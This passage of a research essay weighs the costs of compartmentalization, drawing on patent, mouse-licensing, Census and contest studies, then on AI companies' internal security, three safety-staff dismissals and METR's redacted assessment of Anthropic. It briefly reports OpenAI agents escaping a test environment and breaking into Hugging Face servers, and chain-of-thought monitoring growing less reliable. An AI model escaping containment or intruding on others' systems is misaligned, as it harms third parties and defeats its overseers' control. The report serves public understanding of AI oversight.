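Gross found no detectable loss of citations to secret patents held by contractors of the OSRD, Bush's wartime research office. These contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to others, especially military suppliers, if they stated the purpose of the disclosure and vouched for the recipients. Because this process is close to a need-to-know decision, the result is the most useful one for judging need-to-know rules. It suggests that secrecy does less harm when people have a workable way to ask for access. But the contractors also had a reason to keep developing their inventions because the government was their customer, so the permission rule may not explain the whole difference.

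The government still has this power under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) measures its effect on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Because nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, the study uses citations to the older, public patents that the secret ones built on. Suppose a radar antenna from 1985 improves on one from 1980, and the government hides the 1985 design. Engineers who would have improved on the 1985 antenna would often have cited the 1980 patent too, so the missing work should show up as fewer citations to the 1980 patent.

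De Rassenfosse and colleagues matched 505 older patents whose successors were hidden by secrecy orders with 1,244 similar ones whose successors had stayed public. Both groups had received the same number of citations before the orders. While the orders lasted, the patents with a hidden successor received 1.35 fewer citations each. The researchers report this as a 41% reduction, relative to the average of 3.31 across both groups. The reduction is 36% relative to the comparison group's average of 3.72, and 29% in a statistical model designed for counts. The lost citations had not returned five years after the orders ended.

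These figures cover orders that lasted more than three years. As a check, the economists repeated the analysis for orders that lasted less than a year. These short orders should have had no effect, because the Patent Office then published nothing until it granted a patent, which typically took about two years. The economists found no effect, which makes it more likely that secrecy caused the losses in the main sample.

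Insiders seem to have lost less here too. Citations by defense contractors fell by about 27% of their average, compared with about 72% for everyone else. Contractors may have heard about each other's secret work in other ways, or they may have been more committed to the field.

Both studies measure secrecy from the public, not barriers between cleared colleagues. But an engineer not admitted to a compartment is in much the same position as an outside inventor who can't read a secret patent. The loss from excluding the engineer could be smaller, because a hub may notice what the engineer is missing and pass some of it on. It could also be larger, because people in the same program are more likely than strangers to need each other's results.

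### Mice with conditions attached

Access rules can discourage research even when nothing is secret. In the 1990s DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering mice. Onco mice are prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice let researchers switch off a gene in a chosen tissue. Academic scientists could read all the papers about these mice, but to use the mice they had to buy costly licenses and report to DuPont every year. DuPont could also claim rights over their discoveries. In 1998 and 1999 the company signed agreements with the National Institutes of Health that replaced these terms with a one-page form and a small fee.

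Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, compared these mice with mice the agreements did not cover. Each mouse has a founding paper, which later users normally cite. The final sample had 2,171 mice, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), and the agreements covered about a tenth of them.

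Research with the newly accessible mice increased. Most of the extra citations came from scientists or institutions that had not cited that mouse before. Their papers appeared in a wider range of journals and used keywords that nobody had previously attached to the mouse.

The kind of research that increased depended on what DuPont had restricted. Scientists could already get Onco mice before the agreements, but they had to sign separate licenses as their work moved toward applications. After that requirement ended, citations rose in applied journals. Cre-lox mice had been much harder to get, and the increase for them came in basic research.

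An obvious objection is that openness might discourage people from creating new mice, since others could then profit from their work. Murray and colleagues answer it with a simple model of research in two stages, each done by a different scientist. The value of starting the first stage is

*pA*(*pV* − ψ − *w*) − *w*.

Here *p* is the chance that a stage succeeds, *V* is the value of the finished work and *w* is a scientist's wage. *A* is the chance that the right person turns up to continue the work, and ψ is the extra reward that openness shifts to that person. Openness raises ψ, which hurts whoever starts the work, but it also raises *A*.

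With *p* = 0.5, *V* = 20 and *w* = 1, starting the work is worth 0.8 if results are closed (ψ = 0, *A* = 0.4) and 1.8 if openness raises ψ to 2 and *A* to 0.8. Under openness, the first scientist gives up part of the reward but gains more from the better chance that someone will continue the work. Murray and colleagues report in the version published in 2016 that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice.

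Unlike a need-to-know rule, a license lets anyone who accepts its terms have the mouse, but both discourage the same kind of project. A laboratory that already uses a mouse can continue its existing work, while a newcomer with an unusual idea has to justify the expense before finding out whether the idea is any good. Compartments also lower *A*, because the person best placed to continue a piece of work may never hear of it.

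### Census data, one project at a time

The US Census Bureau runs a civilian system much like clearance plus need to know. Economists who want to study its confidential records on firms or workers must submit a proposal describing their question and the data they need. Reviewers judge the proposal's merit and feasibility, the risk of exposing someone's private information, and the benefit to the bureau. The economists also go through security checks and take an oath that makes them liable to the same penalties as Census employees. Until 2019 they had to work in person at a secure data center, but some can now work remotely. Staff check all results before release.

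Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023), in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, followed 10,060 empirical economists while the U.S. Census Bureau's network of research data centers grew to 31 between 1994 and 2019. They compared economists whose institution got a center with similar economists elsewhere. A local center increased use of the confidential data by 116% to 118% of the average, and increased an economist's publications in leading journals by about 18%.

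Universities competed to host the centers, so the winners might have been departments that were already improving. Nagaraj and Tranchero found no sign of this in the years before the openings. Their interviews suggest that geography mattered more, because officials wanted to spread the centers around the country. Stanford had to wait until 2010 because nearby Berkeley already had a center.

Economists could apply for approval whether or not their city had a center. Those without one could travel to another city or find a coauthor who already had access. The doubling in use after a new center opened therefore came from making the same rules easier to comply with, and perhaps from making more people aware of the data. The study can't show how much research the approval process itself prevents, since everyone in it had to go through that process.

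Much of the gain went to economists who never used the confidential data. They had colleagues who did, or cited papers based on it, and moved toward similar topics and methods. This was possible because the Census Bureau restricts the records but lets researchers publish their findings after review. A compartment usually restricts the findings too, so colleagues without access could not learn from them.

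The burden also falls unevenly. Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026), in *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*, find that the data's users are mostly established researchers at prestigious institutions. Distance matters too. Pittsburgh lost a center at Carnegie Mellon University in 2004. In a Miami Herald interview (2026), Walsh, a Pittsburgh academic, said the city needed a new one, even though there were already 37 elsewhere, because having to travel put people off writing a proposal. A program that judged its access rules by how many requests it refused would miss researchers who never applied.

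### Research on dangerous microbes

The largest measured loss is in biology, but it is also the hardest to interpret. After the 2001 attacks, two American laws restricted who could work with microbes that might serve as weapons and added many procedural steps. Dias and colleagues (2010) examined research on two of these microbes, anthrax and Ebola, before and after the change. Graber's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* reports that papers per million dollars of funding fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola.

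However, funding rose sharply at the same time. When a field suddenly gets a lot more money, some of it goes into buildings, equipment and people who have not yet published. Output per dollar would probably have fallen even without new rules, though nobody knows by how much.

However, the number of papers and authors increased, and more organizations worked together. Research did not become concentrated around a few gatekeeper institutions, although Dias and colleagues had expected it to. They did find that authors came and went faster than before, which was not true of research on *Klebsiella*, a bacterium they used for comparison. In anthrax work that did not require live, virulent bacteria, American scientists also wrote fewer papers with foreign colleagues. Some may have been avoiding the whole subject to be safe.

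Unlike need-to-know rules, which restrict information, these laws control who may handle a microbe, so scientists could still publish and read each other's papers. The results are therefore better evidence of the burden of screening and paperwork than of the harm from separating colleagues.

### Programmers who could read each other's code

The study closest to a randomized trial of compartments is a programming contest. For *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) recruited 733 people through TopCoder, a company that runs such contests, to write software that analyzes genetic sequences quickly and accurately. This was a real problem from Harvard Medical School. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups with similar skills.

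In one group, people worked alone for two weeks and saw only each other's scores. In another, everyone could read and reuse any program as soon as its author submitted it. In the third, people worked alone in the first week and shared their programs in the second.

| | Worked alone | Shared in second week only | Shared throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
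| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The group that shared code constantly produced the best software. Its participants reported about 10 hours of work, compared with 14 in the group that worked alone. Of the 33 people in the sharing group who submitted programs, 30 read other people's code, and they looked at 34 programs each on average.

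But sharing also made people less willing to take part, and the sharing group tried 30% fewer approaches than the isolated group. (Boudreau and Lakhani give the difference as 42%, because the isolated group tried 42% more.) Part of the reason may be that half of the sharing group's prize fund went to people whose code the winners had reused, which left smaller prizes for the best final programs.

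Each set of rules had only one group, so a rerun might have gone differently. For example, somebody in the sharing group might have happened to submit a brilliant program early, which everyone else could then build on. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that sharing always produces better solutions, and put more weight on the trade-off between building on other people's work and trying something new. Innovation Growth Lab, a group that studies innovation policy, suggests that early sharing is more useful when a workable solution already exists. When there isn't one, holding results back may encourage people to test a wider range of ideas.

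Unlike people in a compartmentalized program, every contest participant had the whole problem, so a programmer working alone could still write a complete program. The physicist who needs the engine report to finish the coating can't make up for the missing report by trying harder. The contest therefore probably understates how much separating people slows their work when that work has to fit together.

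### How many conversations do compartments remove?

A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who could talk to each other, so a team of 100 has 4,950. If managers divide the team into ten closed groups of ten, each group has 45 pairs, for a total of 450. The division prevents the other 4,500 pairs, or 91%, from talking.

That figure exaggerates the loss, because nobody talks regularly to 99 colleagues and sensible managers put people who need to work together in the same group. Suppose each person in an open team of 100 would have ten regular contacts, seven of them within their own group of ten. The team would have 500 pairs of people in regular contact, and barring contact between groups would remove 150 of them, or 30%.

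If one of the 100 people may talk to everyone, this adds only 90 pairs who can talk directly, and any two people can then reach each other through that person. For 4,410 pairs, this is the only connection. It works only if that person notices that a remark in one group matters to another and passes it on, and the hidden-profile experiments suggest that people often fail to mention such facts even when they're in the same room.

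Alternatively, each group could name a representative, and the ten representatives could meet. This adds 45 pairs, and no one has to know everything. A question may then have to pass through two intermediaries, either of whom might misunderstand it or decide it isn't worth passing on.

### Can less communication help?

Removing links between people could also help, because people who talk constantly may all settle on the same mediocre idea. *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (Lazer and Friedman, 2007) simulated this with 100 problem-solvers working on one puzzle. Each solution is a string of 20 yes-or-no choices, so there are about a million possible solutions. The value of each choice depends on several of the others, so there are many decent solutions that no single change can improve.

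In each round, a solver copies the best of its neighbors' solutions if that solution is better than its own. Otherwise, the solver changes one choice at random and keeps the change if it helps.

On harder puzzles, a group in which every solver could see every other did better at first, but a group arranged in a line, where each solver could see only the ones next to it, did better in the long run. When all solvers can see each other, they copy the best early solution, improve it until no single change helps, and get stuck. In a line, a good solution takes many rounds to spread, and solvers farther along may find something better before it reaches them. On easy puzzles, in which every improvement leads toward the same best answer, slow communication had no such advantage.

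In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) reached a similar conclusion about scientists testing a theory. In a medical version of the model, doctors choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better or worse. Each doctor uses whichever treatment currently looks better, shares the results with neighbors, and adjusts their beliefs to fit the evidence.

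In Zollman's simulations, groups arranged in a ring, where each member hears from only two others, found the right answer more often than fully connected groups did, but they took longer. If a better treatment does badly in its first trials and all the doctors see all the results, they may all give up on it, and then nobody collects the data that would reveal the mistake. In a ring, some doctors are more likely to miss the bad news and keep testing.

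Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran this kind of model with other settings and found that limited communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that the treatments are nearly equal, there are few scientists, and each trial is small.

For example, if the old treatment works for 50% of patients and the new one for 50.1%, the new one will look worse in nearly half of all trials with 1,000 patients. Misleading results are then so common that it helps if some doctors don't hear about them. If the new treatment works for 55%, it will look worse in fewer than one in 1,000 trials of that size, so keeping results from colleagues only delays the news that it is better.

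In *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online games in which groups of 16 people searched a map for oil. They designed the map to be the kind of problem on which slow networks win in the models, but the networks that spread information quickly did better. The players copied their neighbors less mechanically than Lazer and Friedman's solvers did. Whether they copied or explored depended partly on strategy and on how much better the best spot was than the others.

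The models don't support permanent compartments, even if they are right about hard problems. In a line or a ring, a good idea eventually reaches everyone, but in a set of closed groups it may never spread beyond the group that had it. If ten teams work separately on the same design problem and each has a 20% chance of finding the best design, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. All ten can then use it if they compare results, but if they never do, only two teams will have it on average.

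Secret programs also tend to give compartments different parts of a problem, as the Manhattan Project did with uranium enrichment and bomb design. This division limits communication without producing independent attempts at the same problem. The models apply better to rival laboratories such as Los Alamos and Livermore.

*How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) reports an experiment in which groups of three people looked for the shortest route through a set of cities. Depending on the group, members saw each other's routes after every round, every third round, or never. Groups that never shared routes often found the best one, but their routes were poor on average. Sharing after every round raised the average but made groups less likely to find the best route. Groups that shared every third round did well on both measures,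 and their routes improved most when members saw each other's work after a period apart.

These were short puzzles for groups of three, very different from a weapons program that takes years. The programming contest offers some support on a larger scale. The group that shared only in the second week tried nearly as many approaches as the people who worked alone (25 compared with 27) and had the highest median score of the three groups. But its best program scored 17 points below the best one from the group that shared throughout.

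## How do AI companies divide knowledge among their own staff?

AI researchers long published their methods and shared code freely. The largest AI companies now restrict what their employees may learn from each other, and some have adopted the Pentagon's terminology and rules.

AI companies protect roughly four kinds of information. Model weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the finished model. Training methods are the techniques and settings that make a model better or cheaper to train. The other two are unreleased models and plans for products, deals and research. The *lock down the labs* section of Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, names weights and "algorithmic secrets" (methods) as the two key assets. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, added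 training datasets and hardware, and listed insider threats among the ways Chinese companies could acquire them.

| What the company protects | Where it exists | How it could leak | Controls that suit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very large files on servers | Someone copies the files | Few copies, several approvers, limits on outgoing data |
| Training methods | Code, notes and people's heads | A conversation, a glimpsed screen, a change of job | Need to know, compartments |
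| Unreleased models | A service that staff can query | Someone misuses an account | Access that expires, logs of use |
| Plans | Documents and meetings | A forwarded email, an overheard meeting | Short distribution lists, secure rooms |

### Large files and short ideas

A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes. If the company limits the data leaving its servers to 10 megabits a second, a thief will need about 18 days to send the file out, and somebody may well notice. A two-page description of a training method would take about four thousandths of a second to send at the same speed, and the thief could also memorize it.

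Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had limited the flow of data out of the systems that hold its model weights and required two people to authorize access to the weights. Neither measure keeps researchers from discussing their work. A company can let a thousand employees send questions to a model while allowing almost none of them to copy its weights, so it can protect the weights fairly strictly without much harm to collaboration. Methods can't be protected this way, because a researcher who understands a method well enough to use it can also reveal it to others.

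*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out five security levels. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the first level is enough to stop amateurs, the third is meant for advanced criminal groups or insiders, and the fifth is for a company that a foreign state has made a priority target. RAND's newsletter highlighted three steps that companies could take right away: authorize fewer people to access the weights, set up insider threat programs, and hire outsiders to stage mock attacks. Some researchers still had weights on their laptops, according to the FAR.AI talk.

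RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the framework to methods in 2026. It calls compartmentalization "the central organizing principle" for protecting them, because a few lines of code or a short conversation can reveal one. It defines five levels of insight security. The first two mostly extend ordinary corporate practice. The third adds formal classification, compartments and controls on insider risk, and the top two demand much more of the organization. The report recommends limiting the places where a complete insight exists, which is roughly what the Manhattan District did when it broke up the blueprints of its plants.

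Dividing knowledge among staff could be harder with a training method than with a blueprint. A contractor can build half of a plant without seeing the other half. But when a training run fails, the fault may lie in the data, the code or the way two techniques interact, and the person looking for it can't know in advance which parts of the method will matter.

### OpenAI's tents

The best-known internal system is OpenAI's "information tenting", which the *Financial Times* described in July 2025, citing several unnamed people close to the company. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarizes the account. Only people who had been "read into" a project could see its information, and the restrictions covered code, data and conversations.

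One of the tented projects was o1, a model that OpenAI developed in 2024 under the code name Strawberry. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, the people working on it could discuss it only with colleagues who had been granted access. A tent is therefore a compartment in the Pentagon's sense. It restricts conversation as well as files, whereas scientists inside Los Alamos could talk far more freely.

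The reporting linked the tighter rules to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong model in January 2025 and allegedly trained it partly on ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI said it was investing in security generally and not responding to any one incident. Training on another model's answers, called distillation, requires only the use of the public product, so tents do nothing to prevent it. Tents defend against spies, leakers and employees who leave for a competitor. The last group matters a great deal in California, where the law voids most agreements not to work for a rival.

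One insider told the *Financial Times* that at first "you either had everything or nothing", but that over time OpenAI was giving more people access to only what they needed. Suppose a tent holds six methods and 300 people, and each person has the same invented 0.1% chance of leaking in a year as in the earlier illustration. If everyone in the tent knows all six methods, the company can expect 300 × 0.001 × 6 = 1.8 exposed methods a year. If it splits the tent into six, one for each method, and admits each person to two, the figure falls to 0.6.

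The split also leaves fewer people who can compare two methods. Six methods make 15 pairs, so if the 300 people are spread evenly, 20 people know both methods in each pair. That is probably enough to catch most errors between the two methods. But nobody knows three methods unless the company also appoints hubs. In a smaller company of 30 people, only two would know each pair.

OpenAI described more ordinary controls in a June 2024 post, a year before the tents became public. McKay summarizes the post in *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. Researchers and developers get access through an internal system called AccessManager, which grants only the access a task needs, for a limited time. Several people must approve access to unreleased weights, and the company restricts the traffic leaving the systems that hold them.

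The time limit on access improves on most office practice, where somebody normally has to remember to revoke access and nobody is inconvenienced if they forget. When access expires automatically, anyone who still needs it has a reason to ask for it again.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published less about which employees may know what. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that the company used compartmentalization for its "compute multipliers", improvements that get more out of the same computing power, and told only people who needed to know about them. Google DeepMind's safety framework, in its 2025 versions, recommends one of RAND's security levels for each dangerous capability a model might reach. The framework addresses the theft of model weights, so it doesn't cover whether researchers may discuss training methods with each other.

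### The microphone behind the television

In the autumn of 2026, an OpenAI engineer was accused of trying to secretly record conversations at the company. According to the prosecutors' account in the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), on about September 30 staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company determined that someone had put it there two days earlier. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, technical progress, product plans and dealings with the government.

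The engineer had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and was not authorized to enter the conference room or join its meetings, but cameras recorded him nearby about half a dozen times in September. The room had no camera, so the company installed one. According to the FBI, it filmed him entering and checking behind the television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) adds that he had allegedly used a workplace tool to ask repeatedly about building addresses, meeting rooms and their calendars. The FBI arrested him on October 9.

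He pleaded not guilty on November 6 to a single charge of intercepting oral communications. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on *The Wall Street Journal*, describes both sides' arguments about a possible foreign connection. Prosecutors said the Saudi government had paid for one-way tickets home for the engineer's wife and baby, and that a member of the Saudi military rebooked them after the flight was canceled. The defense replied that this man was the wife's brother-in-law and that she had left because of a visa problem. The complaint doesn't explain what the engineer might have wanted to do with a recording.

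If the allegation is true, OpenAI's internal limits worked in one respect, because the engineer couldn't simply attend the meetings. He allegedly went instead to a place where executives talked to each other. Executives have wide access to information, so a listener could learn more in a room where they meet regularly than at the desks of many engineers. As far as the complaint shows, nobody had restricted the meeting-room calendars, which would help anyone find that room.

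OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. The statement didn't mention methods and plans, which a microphone could pick up from conversations. Staff found the device quickly and its contents were encrypted, so the public can't tell whether it recorded anything useful.

Employees can do harm using only the access their jobs give them. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing the company's AI secrets. They alleged that he had pasted material from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. His job gave him access to the files. A stricter judgment of what he needed to know might have reduced the number of files he could copy, but monitoring had a better chance of catching him copying them.

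### Two small organizations that tried secrecy first

Researchers who worried about AI's dangers were restricting access to their own results years before these cases, mostly because they feared helping others build powerful AI too soon.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, announced in November 2018 that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep a result inside the institute unless someone made a case for releasing it. Nate Soares, then its executive director, hoped the policy would also help them think, since they wouldn't have to consider whether each new idea was safe to publish.

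MIRI withheld research from outsiders and also had some compartments among its own staff. Jessica Taylor, a researcher who left in 2017 as the secrecy was growing, wrote in 2021 that management had told staff not even to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Researchers were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who could put people with similar interests in touch.

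This was an unacknowledged program run through a single hub, in an organization small enough for everyone to have lunch together. Taylor's account is one person's recollection, written four years after the event, in an essay that criticized MIRI in other ways and drew plenty of disagreement.

In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research directions it had started in 2017 had largely failed and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in them to continue. The work might have failed just as badly without secrecy, because the problems were extremely hard and MIRI's leaders had chosen an unusual approach to them. But secrecy made the failure harder to learn from, because outside researchers who never saw the work couldn't point out mistakes while it was going on or easily study it afterward.

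Conjecture, a London start-up that also worked on AI safety, published its internal policy on "infohazards" in July 2022. The policy defines these as information that could do harm if it spread, especially by speeding up the development of powerful AI. It sets three levels: secret information goes only to named individuals, private information goes to a defined group, and public information can go to anyone. The design is helpful because each project states who is inside it, so a new colleague doesn't have to guess. But the policy provides almost no evidence of how much compartmentalization hinders collaboration, because it was written near the start and records what the founders intended.

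### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Safety research tends to cut across compartments. Many companies watch for misbehavior by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. According to the people involved, this monitoring was becoming less reliable in OpenAI's Astra-class models, and the researcher Tomek Korbak investigated why. Anyone investigating such a change would probably need both the monitoring results and the details of how the model was built and trained, and those details are what a company most wants to compartmentalize.

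At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues from its safety staff, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident that July in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examine internal records of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

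In its first statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The company later denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It told NPR that each of the three had violated policy more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators.

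The three give a different account. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies dated October 8, deny leaking to the press and say they acted within the company's norms as they then stood. Each was dismissed over something different, by their telling:

- Korbak was told, verbally and without details, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He replied in public that talking to METR was his job.
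- Balesni was told that the company no longer trusted someone who spoke so much to outside safety groups. Balesni had been working on commitments between companies to keep models monitorable, and reports clearing this work with managers and removing sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang was told that the reason was access to an executive's email. The executive had delegated the inbox for recruiting. Wang says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, that it failed to, and that she reported the problem within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident.

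Forlini (2026) noted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI had not disclosed its specific reasons for the firings, so an outsider can't judge who is right. The company may have evidence that it can't publish without repeating the confidential information, and three people who have just lost their jobs will naturally describe their conduct in the best light.

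If Wang's account is accurate, the inbox is a clear example of access that should have expired. OpenAI's research systems set time limits on access, but this permission seems to have lasted until someone in IT eventually removed it. An employee in that position has more access than she needs and cannot remove it herself.

The central question in Balesni's case is who decides what is sensitive. Government rules don't leave that to the sender's judgment. Balesni describes a looser arrangement, in which a researcher removed the sensitive parts and checked with managers. This can work well among people who trust each other, but it leaves the researcher open to blame if the company later decides that they removed the wrong parts.

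The letter concedes that the rules for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". The 1943 agreement between Chicago and Los Alamos was restrictive, but a chemist who followed it knew he was safe. The three researchers ask OpenAI for a similarly clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety groups.

They also say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is plausible, and it would be a cost that the access rules alone don't show. When people can't tell what they are allowed to share, the cautious ones share much less than the rules permit. Segrè and Abelson both helped the bomb program by going beyond what the rules allowed, and neither lost his job over it. But the three can't easily know how many people at OpenAI have stopped speaking freely, and those who have are unlikely to say so in interviews.

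### Testimony and measurement

All of this evidence about how internal secrecy hinders AI companies and alignment groups is testimony, and none of the sources measured a delay. It comes from unnamed insiders who told a newspaper that tents made it harder to work across teams and slowed development, a former MIRI researcher, and three people in a dispute with the employer that dismissed them. RAND warns in a separate study of security regulation that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and shut out small firms, but this is a policy judgment and includes no figures.

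The testimony is consistent with the measured studies of patents, mice and programming contests, in which restrictions reduced how much people built on each other's work. The effect may differ in size at AI companies, because a tented researcher at OpenAI still has hundreds of talented colleagues and a great deal of computing power, unlike an inventor shut out by a secrecy order in 1943.

AI companies could measure the effects of restricting access much better, because they presumably have most of the data already. An access system can record how long each request takes, who refuses it and whether the requester asks again. Managers could count how often two teams discover that they have run the same expensive experiment. These records, like the Census Bureau's, would miss researchers who never asked, so a company would also need to survey staff without access.

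A cleaner test would copy the design of Gross's study of wartime patents. Companies open restricted projects ("tents") to other staff at different times, when a project is finished or a model comes out. They could measure how often other teams use a method before and after its tent opens, and compare the change with that for methods that stayed closed. If use jumps as soon as the tent opens, the rules were holding back work that colleagues wanted to do.

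## What happens when outsiders get access to AI models project by project?

AI companies usually give outsiders project-scoped access, which is permission to use a model, data or documents for one approved project, within set limits of time and purpose. This works much like admission to a compartment, except that some of the people admitted, called external evaluators, are supposed to tell the public what they found. External evaluators are outside organizations that test an AI company's models or check its claims about risk. The company often keeps a redaction right, a contractual power to remove information from the evaluator's public report.

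METR, the nonprofit that examined OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face break-in, has worked under several versions of these terms. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic gave it unusually wide access but let it publish unusually little of what it saw.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

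EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, calls this "employee-like access". The company had promised stronger outside assessment a month earlier, and it had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

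METR got more than it had expected, but Anthropic could still turn down individual requests (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Accounts differ slightly on whether METR used the company's unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) says METR did not have unrestricted access to them, which leaves room for some use, while Brinsa writes that METR neither asked to try them nor got the chance. Both say METR saw the models' scores, so it probably studied them only through Anthropic's own measurements. An evaluator limited to those measurements can tell when a conclusion doesn't follow from them, but will have trouble telling whether a test was run badly.

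The internal records were still valuable. They showed, for example, when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Someone who watched only public launches would not know that an unreleased model was already helping with the research.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speedup.

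The benchmark figures alone therefore aren't enough to show whether the speedup was modest or dramatic. METR judged it to be about twofold, based partly on other evidence, and most readers will never see the most important parts of that evidence.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with its disclosure terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether the findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions.

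METR included a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The missing evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in methods rather than computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". That reason is both commercial and safety-related. If the missing pages explain how a company doubled its pace, publishing them could help its competitors do the same, and the assessment was about the speed of AI development. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, made both arguments in a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press. He also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

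An outsider can't tell how much each reason influenced a redaction, because either reason could lead to the same redaction. The British scientists on the bomb project had the same difficulty with Groves's rules.

METR recorded Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had explained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* why this reliance is a problem. Readers of a financial audit know roughly which standards the accountant applied, but research on whether AI systems might escape human control has no such standards yet. Cotra points out that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk, and that companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. Researchers can't develop those standards if they never see the evidence behind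 each other's judgments.

METR's description of the missing evidence strengthens Cotra's argument. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure about it. Evidence like this benefits most from extra readers with different assumptions. Two and a half full-time people are few readers, and even they did not all agree.

Anthropic could have more outsiders read the full assessment without publishing anything. It already works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with several more. If one of them read the assessment and said publicly whether it agreed, the public would have two independent judgments.

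Besides redacting material, Anthropic shaped the result by dropping a planned check midway through. The check would have examined how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion on this. The change may have been innocent, but readers can at least ask about it because METR was able to report it.

METR also disclosed some pressures on itself. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives it a continuing reason to soften its criticism. It deserves some credit for disclosing this.

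### A request from Parliament

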